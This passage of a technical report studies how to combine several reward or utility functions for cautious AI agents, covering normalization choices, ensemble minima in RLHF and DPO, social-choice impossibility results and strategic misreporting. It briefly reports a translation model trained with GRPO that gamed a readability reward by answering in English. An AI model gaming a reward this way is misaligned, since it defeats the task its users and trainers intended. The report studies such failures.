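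That reasoning applies only to this setup. The experiments with 25 models showed that reward models with different pretraining disagree in more useful ways, but such models are also less likely to end up with the same constants. The ensembles that could gain most from a minimum may therefore be the ones that most need a correction.

### Subtracting a reference from the features

A minimum can also range over a continuous set of reward functions. Suppose the reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists an answer's features as numbers and θ gives each feature a weight. Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan showed in 2023 how to build a *confidence set* around the best-fitting weights θ̂, which contains the true weights with high probability. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) restates the result. The set is narrow in directions where the compared answers differed and wide in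 directions the comparisons never tested.

A feature with the same value for every answer to a prompt is the extreme case. Its weight plays the part of C(x), and no comparison can reveal it. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan therefore subtract a reference vector v from the features before they take the minimum:

min over θ of θ·(φ − v) = θ̂·(φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v)).

Here f is the radius of the confidence set, Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse finite. In a policy's score, φ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers.

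For example, suppose the first feature is 1 for every answer, and the second is 0 for a plain answer and 3 for an elaborate one. Let θ̂ = (0, 2), f = 3 and λ = 0.01, and let Σ be 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

| Reference | Score of plain answer | Score of elaborate answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30.0 | −25.3 | elaborate |
| Plain answer | 0 | −3.0 | plain |
| Elaborate answer | −15.0 | 0 | elaborate |

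Without a reference, uncertainty about the constant lowers both answers' scores by about 30 points and hides nearly all the uncertainty about how they differ, so the elaborate answer's extra penalty is only 1.3. If we measure from the plain answer, the constant cancels and the elaborate answer's penalty is 9.0, which outweighs its estimated advantage of 6. A reference vector removes the arbitrary constant but makes the choice depend on the reference, as it did for the robot in Lavaland.

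### Centring each policy before the minimum

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability, then the trained model implies the reward

r(x, y) = κ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + κ log Z(x),

where κ is a positive number that controls how closely training keeps to the starting model. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

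*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) combines several such models with a minimum. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one model on each. For each model, PEPO averages the log ratio over the answers to the same prompt in the other subsets, then subtracts this average from the log ratio. The subtraction makes the average recorded answer a reference point with value 0 under every model. PEPO then takes the minimum.

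The log ratio already has a definite zero before this step, because a model's probabilities must sum to 1. The normalizing term is

κ log Z(x) = κ log Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/κ).

If we add C(x) to the reward, this term also rises by C(x), so the log ratio stays the same. The term is a smooth maximum of the model's rewards, like the log-constant offset in Lavaland, except that it weights answers by the starting model's probabilities. PEPO's centring therefore replaces one choice of zero point with another.

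The two zeros can lead to different answers. Suppose the starting model gives three answers equal probability, the three appear equally often in the data, and κ is 1. Only one of the two trained models is confident.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Unsure model | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Combined, without centring | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
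| Combined, with centring | 46% | 49% | 5% |

The last two rows show the minimum, rescaled to sum to 100%. Without centring, the confident model sets the minimum for the second and third answers, and the first answer is the clear favourite. With centring, the first answer is far above average under the confident model but slightly below average under the unsure one, so the second answer comes out slightly ahead.

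Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO when there are finitely many prompts and answers. With high probability, PEPO falls short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C*/N), with other factors held fixed. N is the number of comparisons, and C* is larger if the data seldom include the answers the other policy would give. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO depends on the largest C* of any policy, including poor ones.

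The proof requires enough models for their minimum to be reliably pessimistic. For 1,000 prompts with ten possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the required number is 51. In practice, Barla and colleagues used two to four, and using more than two made the Zephyr and Mistral models worse because each ensemble member had less data.

On 805 varied prompts, models trained with PEPO beat their starting models 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral. The better of two rival methods won 70.7% and 82.8% of the time. Ordinary DPO improved at first and then declined as training went on, while PEPO levelled off.

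These large experiments used a faster version, which takes the lowest probability for each *token* (a word or part of a word) and then rescales, with no centring step. The win rates are therefore evidence for combining models with a minimum, but not for the theory's particular choice of zero. An evaluation that took 1.25 hours with the faster version took about 80 hours on the same type of chip when sampling whole answers by the exact minimum. The theoretical version also computes its average from recorded answers to the same prompt, which don't exist for a user's new question.

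### Removing the constant with regret

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) avoid the constant in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* by treating people's choices as comparisons of regret. They argue that someone judging a half-finished solution imagines how it will continue and what else the model could have written. Regret at each step is the value of continuing optimally minus the value of the step taken. A constant that depends only on the text so far shifts both values equally, so it cancels.

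The alternative is to anchor the reward, but Kim and colleagues object that every anchor relies on a criterion from outside the data. One method subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Another gives the answer "I don't know" a reward of 0, with correct answers above it and incorrect ones below. Under a minimum, an answer would then score higher than "I don't know" only if every reward model gave it a reward above 0.

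The RePO method outperformed ordinary DPO on two tests. On one that corrects for answer length, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters won 55.1% of comparisons after training with RePO and 32.9% after training with DPO. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy was 90.6% with RePO and 87.9% with DPO. A third method, KTO, scored close to RePO on the first test and slightly higher on the second.

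RePO learns from one set of preferences and takes no minimum across candidates, so these results concern regret as an account of human judgement. But if each ensemble member scored answers by minus its regret, each member's constant would still cancel, and a minimum over the members would be minimax regret. If we treat a whole answer as one step, this regret is −κ times DPO's log ratio, so the uncentred minimum in the last example was already a form of minimax regret. However, regret doesn't align the members' units.

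### Reward models for different groups of people

The members of an ensemble are rival guesses at one set of preferences. A related method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group of people and maximizes the average reward of whichever group does worst. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed it in 2024 so that a majority's preferences would not drown out a minority's. For groups u, the objective is

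min over u of { average of r_u(x, y) − a penalty for leaving the starting model }.

The average runs over prompts as well as answers, and the penalty is the same for every group. The constants C(x) therefore combine into one number for each group, which the language model's answers don't affect. But that number helps determine which group counts as worst off. If one group's rewards are low enough merely because of their constants, training will optimize for that group alone.

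Mukherjee and colleagues use the same objective, and neither version of the formula puts the groups' rewards on a common zero or unit. They prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose reward function leads to the most spread-out distribution of answers. But adding a constant to a group's reward can change its place in the ranking without changing that distribution. So the equivalence can't hold for every choice of constants, and they must first be fixed in some other way.

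The unit is harder to defend here than in an ensemble, because groups can differ in how consistently their members judge. Suppose a share t of answers suits the majority and the rest suit the minority, and each group gains 2 units if all the answers suit it rather than none. Randomly flipping a quarter of the minority's labels would cut its measured gain from 2 units to 0.80.

| Zero for each group | Minority's share with clean labels | Minority's share with noisy labels |
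|---|---|---|
| No answers suit it | 50% | 71% |
| All answers suit it | 50% | 29% |

These shares maximize the lower of the two groups' rewards, ignoring the penalty. Although the minority's actual preferences stay the same, noise makes it look badly off and gets it more of the answers when the zero is at the worst outcome. If the zero is at the best outcome, the same noise makes the minority's losses look small and gets it fewer.

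Mukherjee and colleagues focus on a different weakness, the inaccuracy of a minority's reward model when the minority provides few comparisons. They trained language models to write film reviews for a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF approached equal scores only when the minority made up about 20% of the population.

Their method uses one set of learned features for all the groups and gives each group its own weights on them, which improved win rates by up to 20%. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. This limits how much the groups' scales can differ, but it doesn't make a unit of reward mean the same thing for each group.

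### Dividing each reward by its spread

Researchers have paid more attention to scale when training on a sum of several rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt, adds up each output's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Outputs with above-average totals then become more likely. The subtraction removes C(x), but the division can't balance the rewards against each other because they have already been added together.

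*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the training signal is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training. To correct this, MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together, which makes both correlations 0.71.

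They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In one case, a Llama model trained with GRPO scored 0.99 on readability by answering in English, since text without Japanese characters contains no difficult Japanese words. On average, GRPO raised the model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. MO-GRPO raised both slightly, to 0.69 and 0.66. An AI judge not used in training preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, and GRPO's to the original model's 35.6% of the time.

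Separate scaling also preserves some information that GRPO discards. Suppose a prompt has two sampled outputs, and one scores 1 higher than the other on the first reward and the same on the second. GRPO gives them signals of 1 and −1. If the better output scores 1 higher on both rewards, GRPO still gives 1 and −1, but MO-GRPO gives 2 and −2.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that shifting or stretching any of the rewards leaves MO-GRPO's ranking of outputs unchanged. This also holds for a minimum, because shifting or stretching a reward doesn't change its standardized values. RVPO, the soft-minimum method mentioned earlier, relies on this. The equal correlations don't carry over to a minimum, because that result is about a sum, like the equal-say argument for variance.

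Suppose two rewards score the same eight outputs. The first gives 0 to one output, a rare failure, and 1 to the other seven. The second gives 1 to a different output, a rare success, and 0 to the other seven.

| | Failure | Each ordinary output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, standardized | −2.65 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second reward, standardized | −0.38 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| Sum | −3.02 | 0 | 3.02 |
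| Minimum | −2.65 | −0.38 | 0.38 |

The sum treats the failure and the success symmetrically. Under the minimum, the failure is 2.27 below an ordinary output, and the success is only 0.76 above one. A designer who wants caution may welcome this, but the two rewards no longer have equal influence.

Standardizing within a group also magnifies small differences. If eight answers are equally good on what a reward model measures, and its scores for them differ only because of its errors, standardizing gives those errors the same spread as real differences elsewhere. The errors add noise to the training signal when the scores are summed, but when the system takes the minimum, a single error can give a low score to an answer that the other models correctly rank first.

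Another problem is that the group changes as the language model learns. Suppose two reward models both had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers to a prompt. After some training, the first has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second is unchanged. One new answer scores 2.5 and 0.5 under the two models, and another scores 3.5 and −0.5. Standardizing with the current group gives the first answer −1 and 0.5 and the second 1 and −0.5, so the minimum prefers the second answer. The minimum no longer reflects that the first reward has improved a lot and the second hasn't improved at all.

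A designer could freeze the means and standard deviations at the starting model's values. The minimum would then prefer the first answer, and training would concentrate on whichever normalized reward was lowest. Freezing makes the starting model's average answer a lasting reference point, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as any other reference point. It also requires several sampled answers for each prompt, because subtracting a single average over all prompts would not remove the C(x) terms.

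## Does the choice survive adding, removing or duplicating options?

When a training method standardizes rewards within a group of sampled answers, each answer's score depends partly on the other answers in the group. Any normalization that calculates its zero or unit from the available options likewise makes each option's score depend on the others, so a new option can change the choice among the old ones.

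In the running example, A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 2 under u1, and 1, 4 and 6 under u2. The minimum rule chooses B with these numbers, and it still does if we normalize them by range or variance, or use regret instead. The tests below change the list of options but not the preferences that u1 and u2 represent.

### A catastrophe that nobody would choose

We now add an option D, worth −90 under u1 and 2 under u2. Both utility functions rank D below B and C, so D cannot win. Range normalization gives the following values:

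| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1, normalized | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 |
| u2, normalized | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0 |

With D added, the agent chooses C instead of B, even though C has the lowest u1 value of the original three options. D stretches u1's range from 8 to 100, which squeezes A, B and C into the top 8% of u1's scale. B's normalized u1 value rises from 0.5 to 0.96, so u2 replaces u1 as the binding candidate for B. For C, u1 still binds, but its value is now 0.92, which is high enough for C to win.

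Variance normalization gives the same result, with scores of −1.17, 0.39, 0.48 and −1.73 for A, B, C and D. Under both methods, the choice also switches to C if the agent maximizes the sum of the normalized values, or the soft-minimum with equal credences at any sharpness. Under range normalization, the switch happens once D's value under u1 falls below −10. If u2 also gave D −90, adding D would compress both candidate utility functions about equally, and the agent would still choose B.

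So u1 loses its influence over ordinary choices because it gives the dangerous option D a very low utility and u2 does not. This is a problem for a cautious agent, which considers several candidates so that at least one will reflect a danger the others leave out. Options like D are common. A driver, for example, can nearly always swerve into oncoming traffic.

Making D available is no reason to change u1's influence, though perhaps the smaller influence is the right one. One could argue that the differences among A, B and C are small under u1, since it assigns C the same expected utility as a lottery with a 92% chance of A and an 8% chance of D. But that was also true before D became available, when range normalization treated the drop from A to C as u1's entire range.

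### An opportunity that nobody would take

D doesn't affect minimax regret, because regret depends on each candidate's best option and D isn't the best option under either one. An option E, worth 20 under u1 and −50 under u2, does affect it.

| | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under u1 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Regret under u2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 56 |
| Worst regret | 10 | 14 | 18 | 56 |

Adding E raises u1's best value from 10 to 20, which adds 10 to the regret of A, B and C under u1. All three now have their largest regret under u1, so the agent switches from B to A, even though it rejects E by a wide margin.

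The next table shows the minimum rule's choice after each change, including listing A five times. Mean-max normalization sets each candidate's zero at its mean utility, while the random-dictator method sets it at the candidate's expected utility from a lottery over all the candidates' favourite options.

| Method | A, B, C | D added | E added | A listed five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | B | B | B | B |
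| Regret | B | B | A | B |
| Random dictator | B | B | A | B |
| Range | B | C | A | B |
| Mean-max | B | C | A | A |
| Variance | B | C | A | A |

Unnormalized utilities pass every test because each option's score depends only on its own values, but their zeros and units are arbitrary. Normalizing with a reference point or a pair of anchors chosen beforehand also passes.

### Listing one option several times

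The five copies of A could be one plan saved under five file names. If we count each copy as a separate option, u1's mean rises from 6 to 8.3 and u2's falls from 3.7 to 2.1. B is now well below average under u1, while A is closer to average under u2. With variance normalization, A wins with a score of −0.61, against −0.78 for B and −2.16 for C. With only four copies, B would still win, scoring −0.65 against A's −0.68.

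The copies matter here mainly because they shift the zero points of the normalized utilities. If we maximize the sum of the same normalized utilities instead, we choose B however many copies of A we add. Copies don't affect range normalization, because a copy can't be better than the best option or worse than the worst.

Deleting exact copies is easy, but near-copies are harder to handle because someone has to decide how different two options must be to count as separate. For example, two plans might differ only in the colour of a folder, or two answers only by a comma.

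### Armstrong's three tests

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five normalizations using duplicates and two other tests. The negation test requires a utility function and its negation to get the same scale. The test of indistinguishable worlds requires that it make no difference if a situation is split into versions that differ only in ways that affect no candidate's utility.

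| What the method equalizes | Negation | Duplicates | Indistinguishable worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range) | passes | passes | passes |
| Mean to best | fails | fails | passes |
| Worst to mean | fails | fails | passes |
| Variance | passes | fails | fails |
| Average gap between two options | passes | fails | fails |

To see how variance fails the last test, suppose an agent will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2, and will learn which before it acts. One candidate cares only about the first problem and the other only about the second. Each candidate's utility has a standard deviation of 1 over the possible actions in the problem it cares about. A policy specifies an action for each problem, so each candidate's expected utility has a standard deviation of 1/2 over all policies.

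Now suppose that in the second problem a distant star may look slightly redder or slightly bluer, with equal chances. A policy can specify a different action for each colour, so the second problem becomes two problems with probability 1/4 each. When we pick a policy at random, its actions for the two colours are independent, so the variance is

(1/4)² + (1/4)² = 1/8.

The standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so variance normalization scales the second candidate up by 41%. With a hundred equally likely shades, it would scale the candidate up by a factor of ten. The candidate's range stays the same, because the best policy picks the best action for every shade, the worst policy picks the worst, and the differences between the two policies still add up to the same total.

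Armstrong considers this a big worry. If the colour of the ink in a proposal can change the weight of a moral theory, an agent can't ignore irrelevant facts.

Range also passes the negation test, because reversing a utility function swaps its best and worst options without changing the distance between them. Armstrong calls range the dumbest of the five methods, yet it is the only one that passes all three tests. He still finds it conceptually doubtful because it equalizes the distance between perfect utopia and perfect dystopia, and he sees no clear reason why the dystopia should matter to an agent trying to reach the best outcome. He also suspects it invites extortion.

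In a comment, he softens the criticism slightly, noting that the range covers the expected utilities of policies, not the utilities of every possible outcome. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of −90 and a 99% chance of 10 has an expected utility of 9, which is within u1's old range, so it changes nothing. D changes the choice only if the agent has a policy that makes the catastrophe likely.

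These tests don't cover D and E. Armstrong notes that all five methods violate independence of other options, and that every normalization must do so unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets a single candidate dictate the choice.

### How free rescaling leads to a dictator

The reason goes back to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about rules for combining people's rankings. Amartya Sen let the rules use utility numbers too, but found that the impossibility remains if we may rescale each person's utility separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

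The argument begins by requiring that shifting or stretching any one candidate utility function never changes the agent's ranking, and that the ranking of two options depends only on the values the candidates give those two.

Take A and B. Under u1 they are worth 10 and 6, and if we subtract 6 and divide by 4, they become 1 and 0. More generally, if a candidate ranks x above y, replacing u with

(u − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y))

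gives x the value 1 and y the value 0. Under u2, where B is better, the same kind of rescaling gives A 0 and B 1. It would give the same result if B were worth 4,000 under u2 instead of 4. By the first requirement, none of these rescalings may affect the ranking of A and B, and by the second, no other option may affect it. All that is left is which of the two options each candidate prefers.

Like the society in Arrow's theorem, the agent now has only individual rankings to work with. Suppose there are at least three options, and the agent must have a consistent ranking whatever the candidates' preferences are and must follow the candidates whenever they all agree. Then, by Arrow's theorem, one candidate is a dictator, meaning that whenever it ranks one option above another, so does the agent.

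The two-candidate case shows how control spreads from one pair of options to the others. Suppose the agent sides with u1 whenever u1 prefers A to B and u2 prefers B to A. If u1 ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst and u2 ranks them B, C, A, the agent ranks A above B because it sides with u1 on that pair, and B above C because both candidates do. To be consistent, it must then rank A above C, although only u1 does. Since the agent's ranking of A and C can't depend on other options, it must side with u1 whenever u1 prefers A to C and u2 prefers C to A. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends u1's control to all pairs.

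A narrow method normalizes utilities separately within each decision. In an appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use an example with three theories to show that every such method can lead to cyclic choices if no single theory dictates the outcome.

| | Theory R (credence 40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
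|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the agent chooses between two options, normalizing puts them the same distance apart under every theory. The credence-weighted sum is then higher for the option that ranks first under theories with more than half the credence. B beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%.

Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this. In each pair, each option is the worse one under some theory, so the plain minimum rule ties them. If we break the ties with leximin, which compares the next-lowest values, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, as before. An agent that meets the options one at a time and keeps the winner of each comparison ends up with whichever option it meets last.

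The agent might avoid this problem by looking at more than two options at once, since three options give more information than a pair. Under u2, for example, B is three-fifths of the way from A to C, and no rescaling changes that. We could therefore weaken independence to require only that the agent's preferences over a set of outcomes, and over lotteries among them, depend on the candidates' preferences over that same set.

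Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would still hold when people and society have preferences over lotteries. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for rules that are also continuous, meaning that small changes in individual preferences can't make the combined preferences jump. Without continuity, the impossibility no longer holds. But an agent that learns its candidates from noisy data has good reason to want continuity, because otherwise a tiny estimation error could overturn its preferences. Range normalization avoids the impossibility by violating even the weaker form of independence, since deleting D changes how the agent ranks A, B and C.

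### Free zeros or independence

So far, both the zero and the unit of each candidate have been free. If the candidates already share a unit and only the zeros are free, the minimum rule and minimax regret fail in opposite ways. John Milnor studied this conflict in *Games Against Nature* (1951), where a player chooses a row of a payoff table without knowing which column, or state of the world, is real. In this report, the columns are candidates.

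Two of Milnor's conditions are that the ranking of existing rows should not change when we add a constant to every payoff in one column, or when we add a new row. The minimum rule meets the condition on new rows but fails the one on constants, as it did when adding 10 to u2 moved the choice from B to A. Minimax regret is unaffected by constants but fails the condition on new rows, as it did with E.

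TU Delft's lecture *Games Against Nature* (2010) treats a constant added to a column as a bonus or penalty from nature. It rates keeping the choice unaffected by such bonuses as less important than keeping it unaffected by new rows. That is reasonable if the bonus is real. But if the candidate utility functions have arbitrary zero points, the constant only changes how we write the same preferences, so the agent's choice must not depend on it.

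If the labels of the columns don't matter and a row that is better in every column ranks higher, then only the equal-weight average satisfies both conditions. This result is Milnor's, and Maskin (1979) sets it out in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*.

The running example shows why. A is worth 10 under u1 and 1 under u2. We can compare it with an imaginary option worth 5.5 under both. If we subtract 5.5 from every value of u1 and 1 from every value of u2, A is worth 4.5 and 0, and the imaginary option is worth 0 and 4.5. These are the same numbers with the candidates swapped, so the two options must rank equal. By the same reasoning, B ranks equal to an option worth 5 under both candidates. Since 5.5 is better than 5 under both, A ranks above B, as it does when we add each option's values.

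Swapping the candidates makes sense only if a unit of u1 is worth as much as a unit of u2. If we multiply u2 by 10, A scores 10 on both functions, B scores 6 on u1 and 40 on u2, and the same argument puts B above A. The theorem therefore doesn't help an agent that doesn't already know how the units compare.

Milnor also showed that the minimum rule is the only one that satisfies a different list of conditions. Among other changes, this list replaces indifference to constants with the condition that repeating a column makes no difference. The minimum meets this condition because a second copy of u2 leaves every option's lowest value unchanged. The equal-weight average fails it, since a second copy of u2 would raise the totals of A, B and C to 12, 14 and 14, and A would no longer have the highest total.

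Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find a gap in Milnor's result for the minimum in this case. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in one state and 10, 20 and 25 in the other. The minimum rule then depends only on the first state. But a rule that ignores that state and takes the minimum over the rest also satisfies all of Milnor's conditions. His proof swaps payoffs between states, which is impossible if they have no payoffs in common. Puppe and Schlag repair the result by requiring some overlap in payoffs and adding a condition.

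When the candidates' zero points can be set freely, the overlap is arbitrary, because shifting one candidate's utilities by 10 in either direction removes it in the running example. The agent therefore can't use Milnor's conditions to determine which candidate to be cautious about until someone has aligned the zeros.

Puppe and Schlag also note that a new option can't change how minimax regret ranks the old ones if, under each candidate, some old option is at least as good as the new one. D meets this condition, but E doesn't. *Maximin joy*, a rule that measures utility under each candidate from the worst option, can be affected only by a new option that is worse than all the others under some candidate. D is worst under u1, so adding it raises the joy of A, B and C under u1 to 100, 96 and 92. Their joy under u2 stays at 0, 3 and 5, and the choice moves from B to C.

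### Fixing the options used for normalizing

An agent can keep range normalization and still pass the tests with D and E if a designer fixes the *normalization set* beforehand. This set contains the options used to find each candidate's best and worst values, and it can differ from the set of options the agent can choose. If the normalization set is A, B and C, then D gets −11.5 under u1 when it becomes available, and the agent still chooses B. If the normalization set also includes D, the agent chooses C, even when D isn't available.

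Normalizing over a set of options replaces the arbitrary choice of a zero and a unit for u1 with an arbitrary choice of set. A designer who can't justify the zero and unit directly has to explain instead why D belongs in the set.

Even with a fixed set, the agent's choice between two options can depend on the value of a third. Suppose the set includes D, and new evidence leads us to raise D's value under u1 from −90 to 2. The agent then switches from C to B, although the values of B and C are unchanged under both candidates and D may never be available. The method avoids having a dictator by dropping the requirement that the agent's ranking of two options depend only on the candidates' values for those two.

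According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, surprisingly little has been said in defence of that requirement. Arrow defended it by arguing that we can observe people's preferences only among feasible options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected, using the American presidential election of 2000 as an example. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, arguably did. Arrow's argument is weaker still for candidate utility functions, because an agent can often calculate the utility that a candidate function assigns to an unavailable option. Those values may also be the agent's only evidence of how much is at stake according to that function.

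A project on heart transplants gives a practical example of a fixed set. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare the overall results of hypothetical allocation systems on six measures, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. They kept these hypothetical results separate from the set of achievable results because the achievable set changes with the supply of donors and with medical practice. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, described each person by six non-negative weights that sum to 1, and then averaged the weights.

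Making the weights sum to 1 is in effect range normalization over every combination of the six scaled measures, since moving all of them from 0 to 1 is then worth exactly 1 to everybody. New allocation policies can't change this normalization, but it depends on where each measure's 0 and 1 are set and on the decision to constrain the weights this way.

Zilberstein and colleagues also use weights whose squares sum to 1. These represent each person's preferences equally well, but their average across people can differ. If one person cares only about the first of two measures and another cares equally about both, the averaged weights have a ratio of 3 to 1 when each person's weights sum to 1, and about 2.4 to 1 when their squares do.

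Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject normalizing moral theories over every conceivable option, although doing so might seem less arbitrary. One of their reasons is that on many moral views, the value of an option depends on what else the agent could have done. For example, rescuing one person may be admirable if the alternative is to rescue nobody, but wrong if rescuing five would have been as easy.

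### Fixing a distribution over options

Variance normalization needs a list of options and a probability for each. With fixed probabilities, duplicating an option doesn't change the choice as long as the copies share the original's probability. For example, if A, B and C each have probability one third, and five copies of A split A's third, the agent still chooses B.

A fixed distribution also gives rare catastrophes less weight. Suppose D has probability q, and A, B and C divide the rest equally. With variance normalization, the minimum rule switches from B to C when q rises to about 14%. With range normalization, it chooses C even if q is one in a billion, as long as D is in the set. In this respect, variance normalization is better for an agent that always has some disastrous options, but the agent's everyday choices then depend on how likely it thinks those options are.

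Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would equalize the expected variance across all the sets of options an agent might face, using probabilities from the agent's prior. If the agent used its current beliefs instead, it might choose A knowing that its beliefs after choosing A would make it wish it had chosen B.

A fixed prior avoids this problem, but it may have no further justification. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that, on a subjective view of probability, the prior is simply a psychological fact about the agent. Two agents with the same moral theories, credences and options could therefore act differently because one of them had originally expected to face more choices about lying.

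### Accepting dependence on the menu

The remaining possibility is to let the choice depend on which options are available. For an agent that minimizes regret, this dependence is intended. Once E is available, choosing B means passing up 14 units under u1 instead of 4, and an agent that cares about missed opportunities should take that into account. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as a sign that someone perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that they can't express as definite probabilities. On that reading, the agent switches from B to A because it has no settled exchange rate between u1 and u2 and uses the menu to set one, which needn't be a mistake in reasoning.

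This defence works better for E than for D, because u1 ranks E above every other option, while both candidates rank D below B and C. The defence also doesn't remove the cycles. Unless the agent plans for a whole series of decisions at once, somebody who controls the order in which it is offered A, B and C can control which one it ends up with.

An agent that accepts that its choice depends on the menu of options still has to decide which options to include. A self-driving car approaching a junction can turn left, turn right, stop, or drive into the crowd on the pavement. Under range normalization, a candidate utility function that assigns a terrible value to hitting pedestrians has almost no influence on which way the car turns if the menu includes everything the car could physically do. It keeps its influence if the menu includes only the manoeuvres that the planning software proposes.

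## Can anyone gain by distorting a candidate?

Whoever writes the car's menu of manoeuvres can influence which way the car turns, and may prefer one direction. A designer has the same kind of influence over the running example. She can get B by normalizing over A, B and C, get C by adding D to the normalization set, or get A by making A the reference point. People can also misreport what they want if their answers become candidates, as when reward models are trained on different groups' choices.

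An agent that can change its own options has less to gain. Range normalization ranks C above B when D is available and B above C when it isn't, so the agent has no reason to remove D in the first case or create it in the second. However, a part of the system trained to serve u1 alone would benefit from removing D.

When an agent is honestly unsure between moral theories, there is nobody who could lie. Newberry and Ord (2021) use this in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, where they imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small party is worth bargaining with. In fact, the agent takes the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary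 delegates don't. Newberry and Ord suggest that we could also stipulate that the delegates report truthfully.

A mistake can still change the agent's choice just as a lie would. This happens if the data used to learn u1 contain nothing like D and the learned function gives D a value of 2 instead of −90. But a liar would look for the false value that helps them most, which a mistake would produce only by chance.

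### Exaggerated stakes and low levels

Suppose u1 comes from Ann's report (10, 6 and 2 for A, B and C) and u2 comes from Ben's (1, 4 and 6). If the agent maximizes the sum, Ben can get his favourite, C, by multiplying his numbers by anything above 2. Ann can respond by multiplying hers by more. Under the unnormalized minimum, Ben can get C by subtracting 10 from his numbers, which makes him look badly off whatever happens. The same lie works under the soft-minimum, where lowering a candidate's numbers acts like raising its credence. Nobody could detect the lie from Ben's choices, because the new numbers represent the same preferences as the old ones.

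A shared zero and unit would stop these lies, but Ann and Ben could still misreport the value of a particular option. Suppose waiting is worth 0 to both, they agree on the unit, and the agent uses the minimum rule. Ann can claim that B and C are each worth −1 to her, and Ben can claim the same about A and B.

| Who lies | Choice | True value to Ann | True value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B | 6 | 4 |
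| Ann | A | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | C | 2 | 6 |
| Both | wait | 0 | 0 |

Each gains by lying if the other is honest. If both lie, the agent does nothing, even though any of the three plans would be better for both of them.

Under minimax regret, Ann can gain from a different lie, which is to overstate the value of an option the agent won't choose. Suppose a further option is worth 5 to Ann and −50 to Ben. If Ann reports it as 20, it has the same effect as option E, and the agent switches from B to A. The lie works only if Ben's report keeps the agent from choosing the overstated option. If Ann instead claimed that D was worth 20, D's largest regret would be Ben's 4, and the agent would choose D, the catastrophe.

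### Hiding a catastrophe

Option D is truly worth −90 to Ann and 2 to Ben. When D is available and Ann reports its value truthfully, normalizing by range or variance leads the agent to choose C, Ann's least favourite of the three ordinary options. Suppose she instead reports D's value as 2.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's report, normalized by range | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's report, normalized by range | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
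| Lowest value | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now chooses B, which gives Ann 6 instead of 2. With range normalization, any report for D between 2 and −10 has this effect. The lie also works with variance normalization, and with a sum instead of a minimum. The person D would hurt most therefore has a reason to understate how bad it is.

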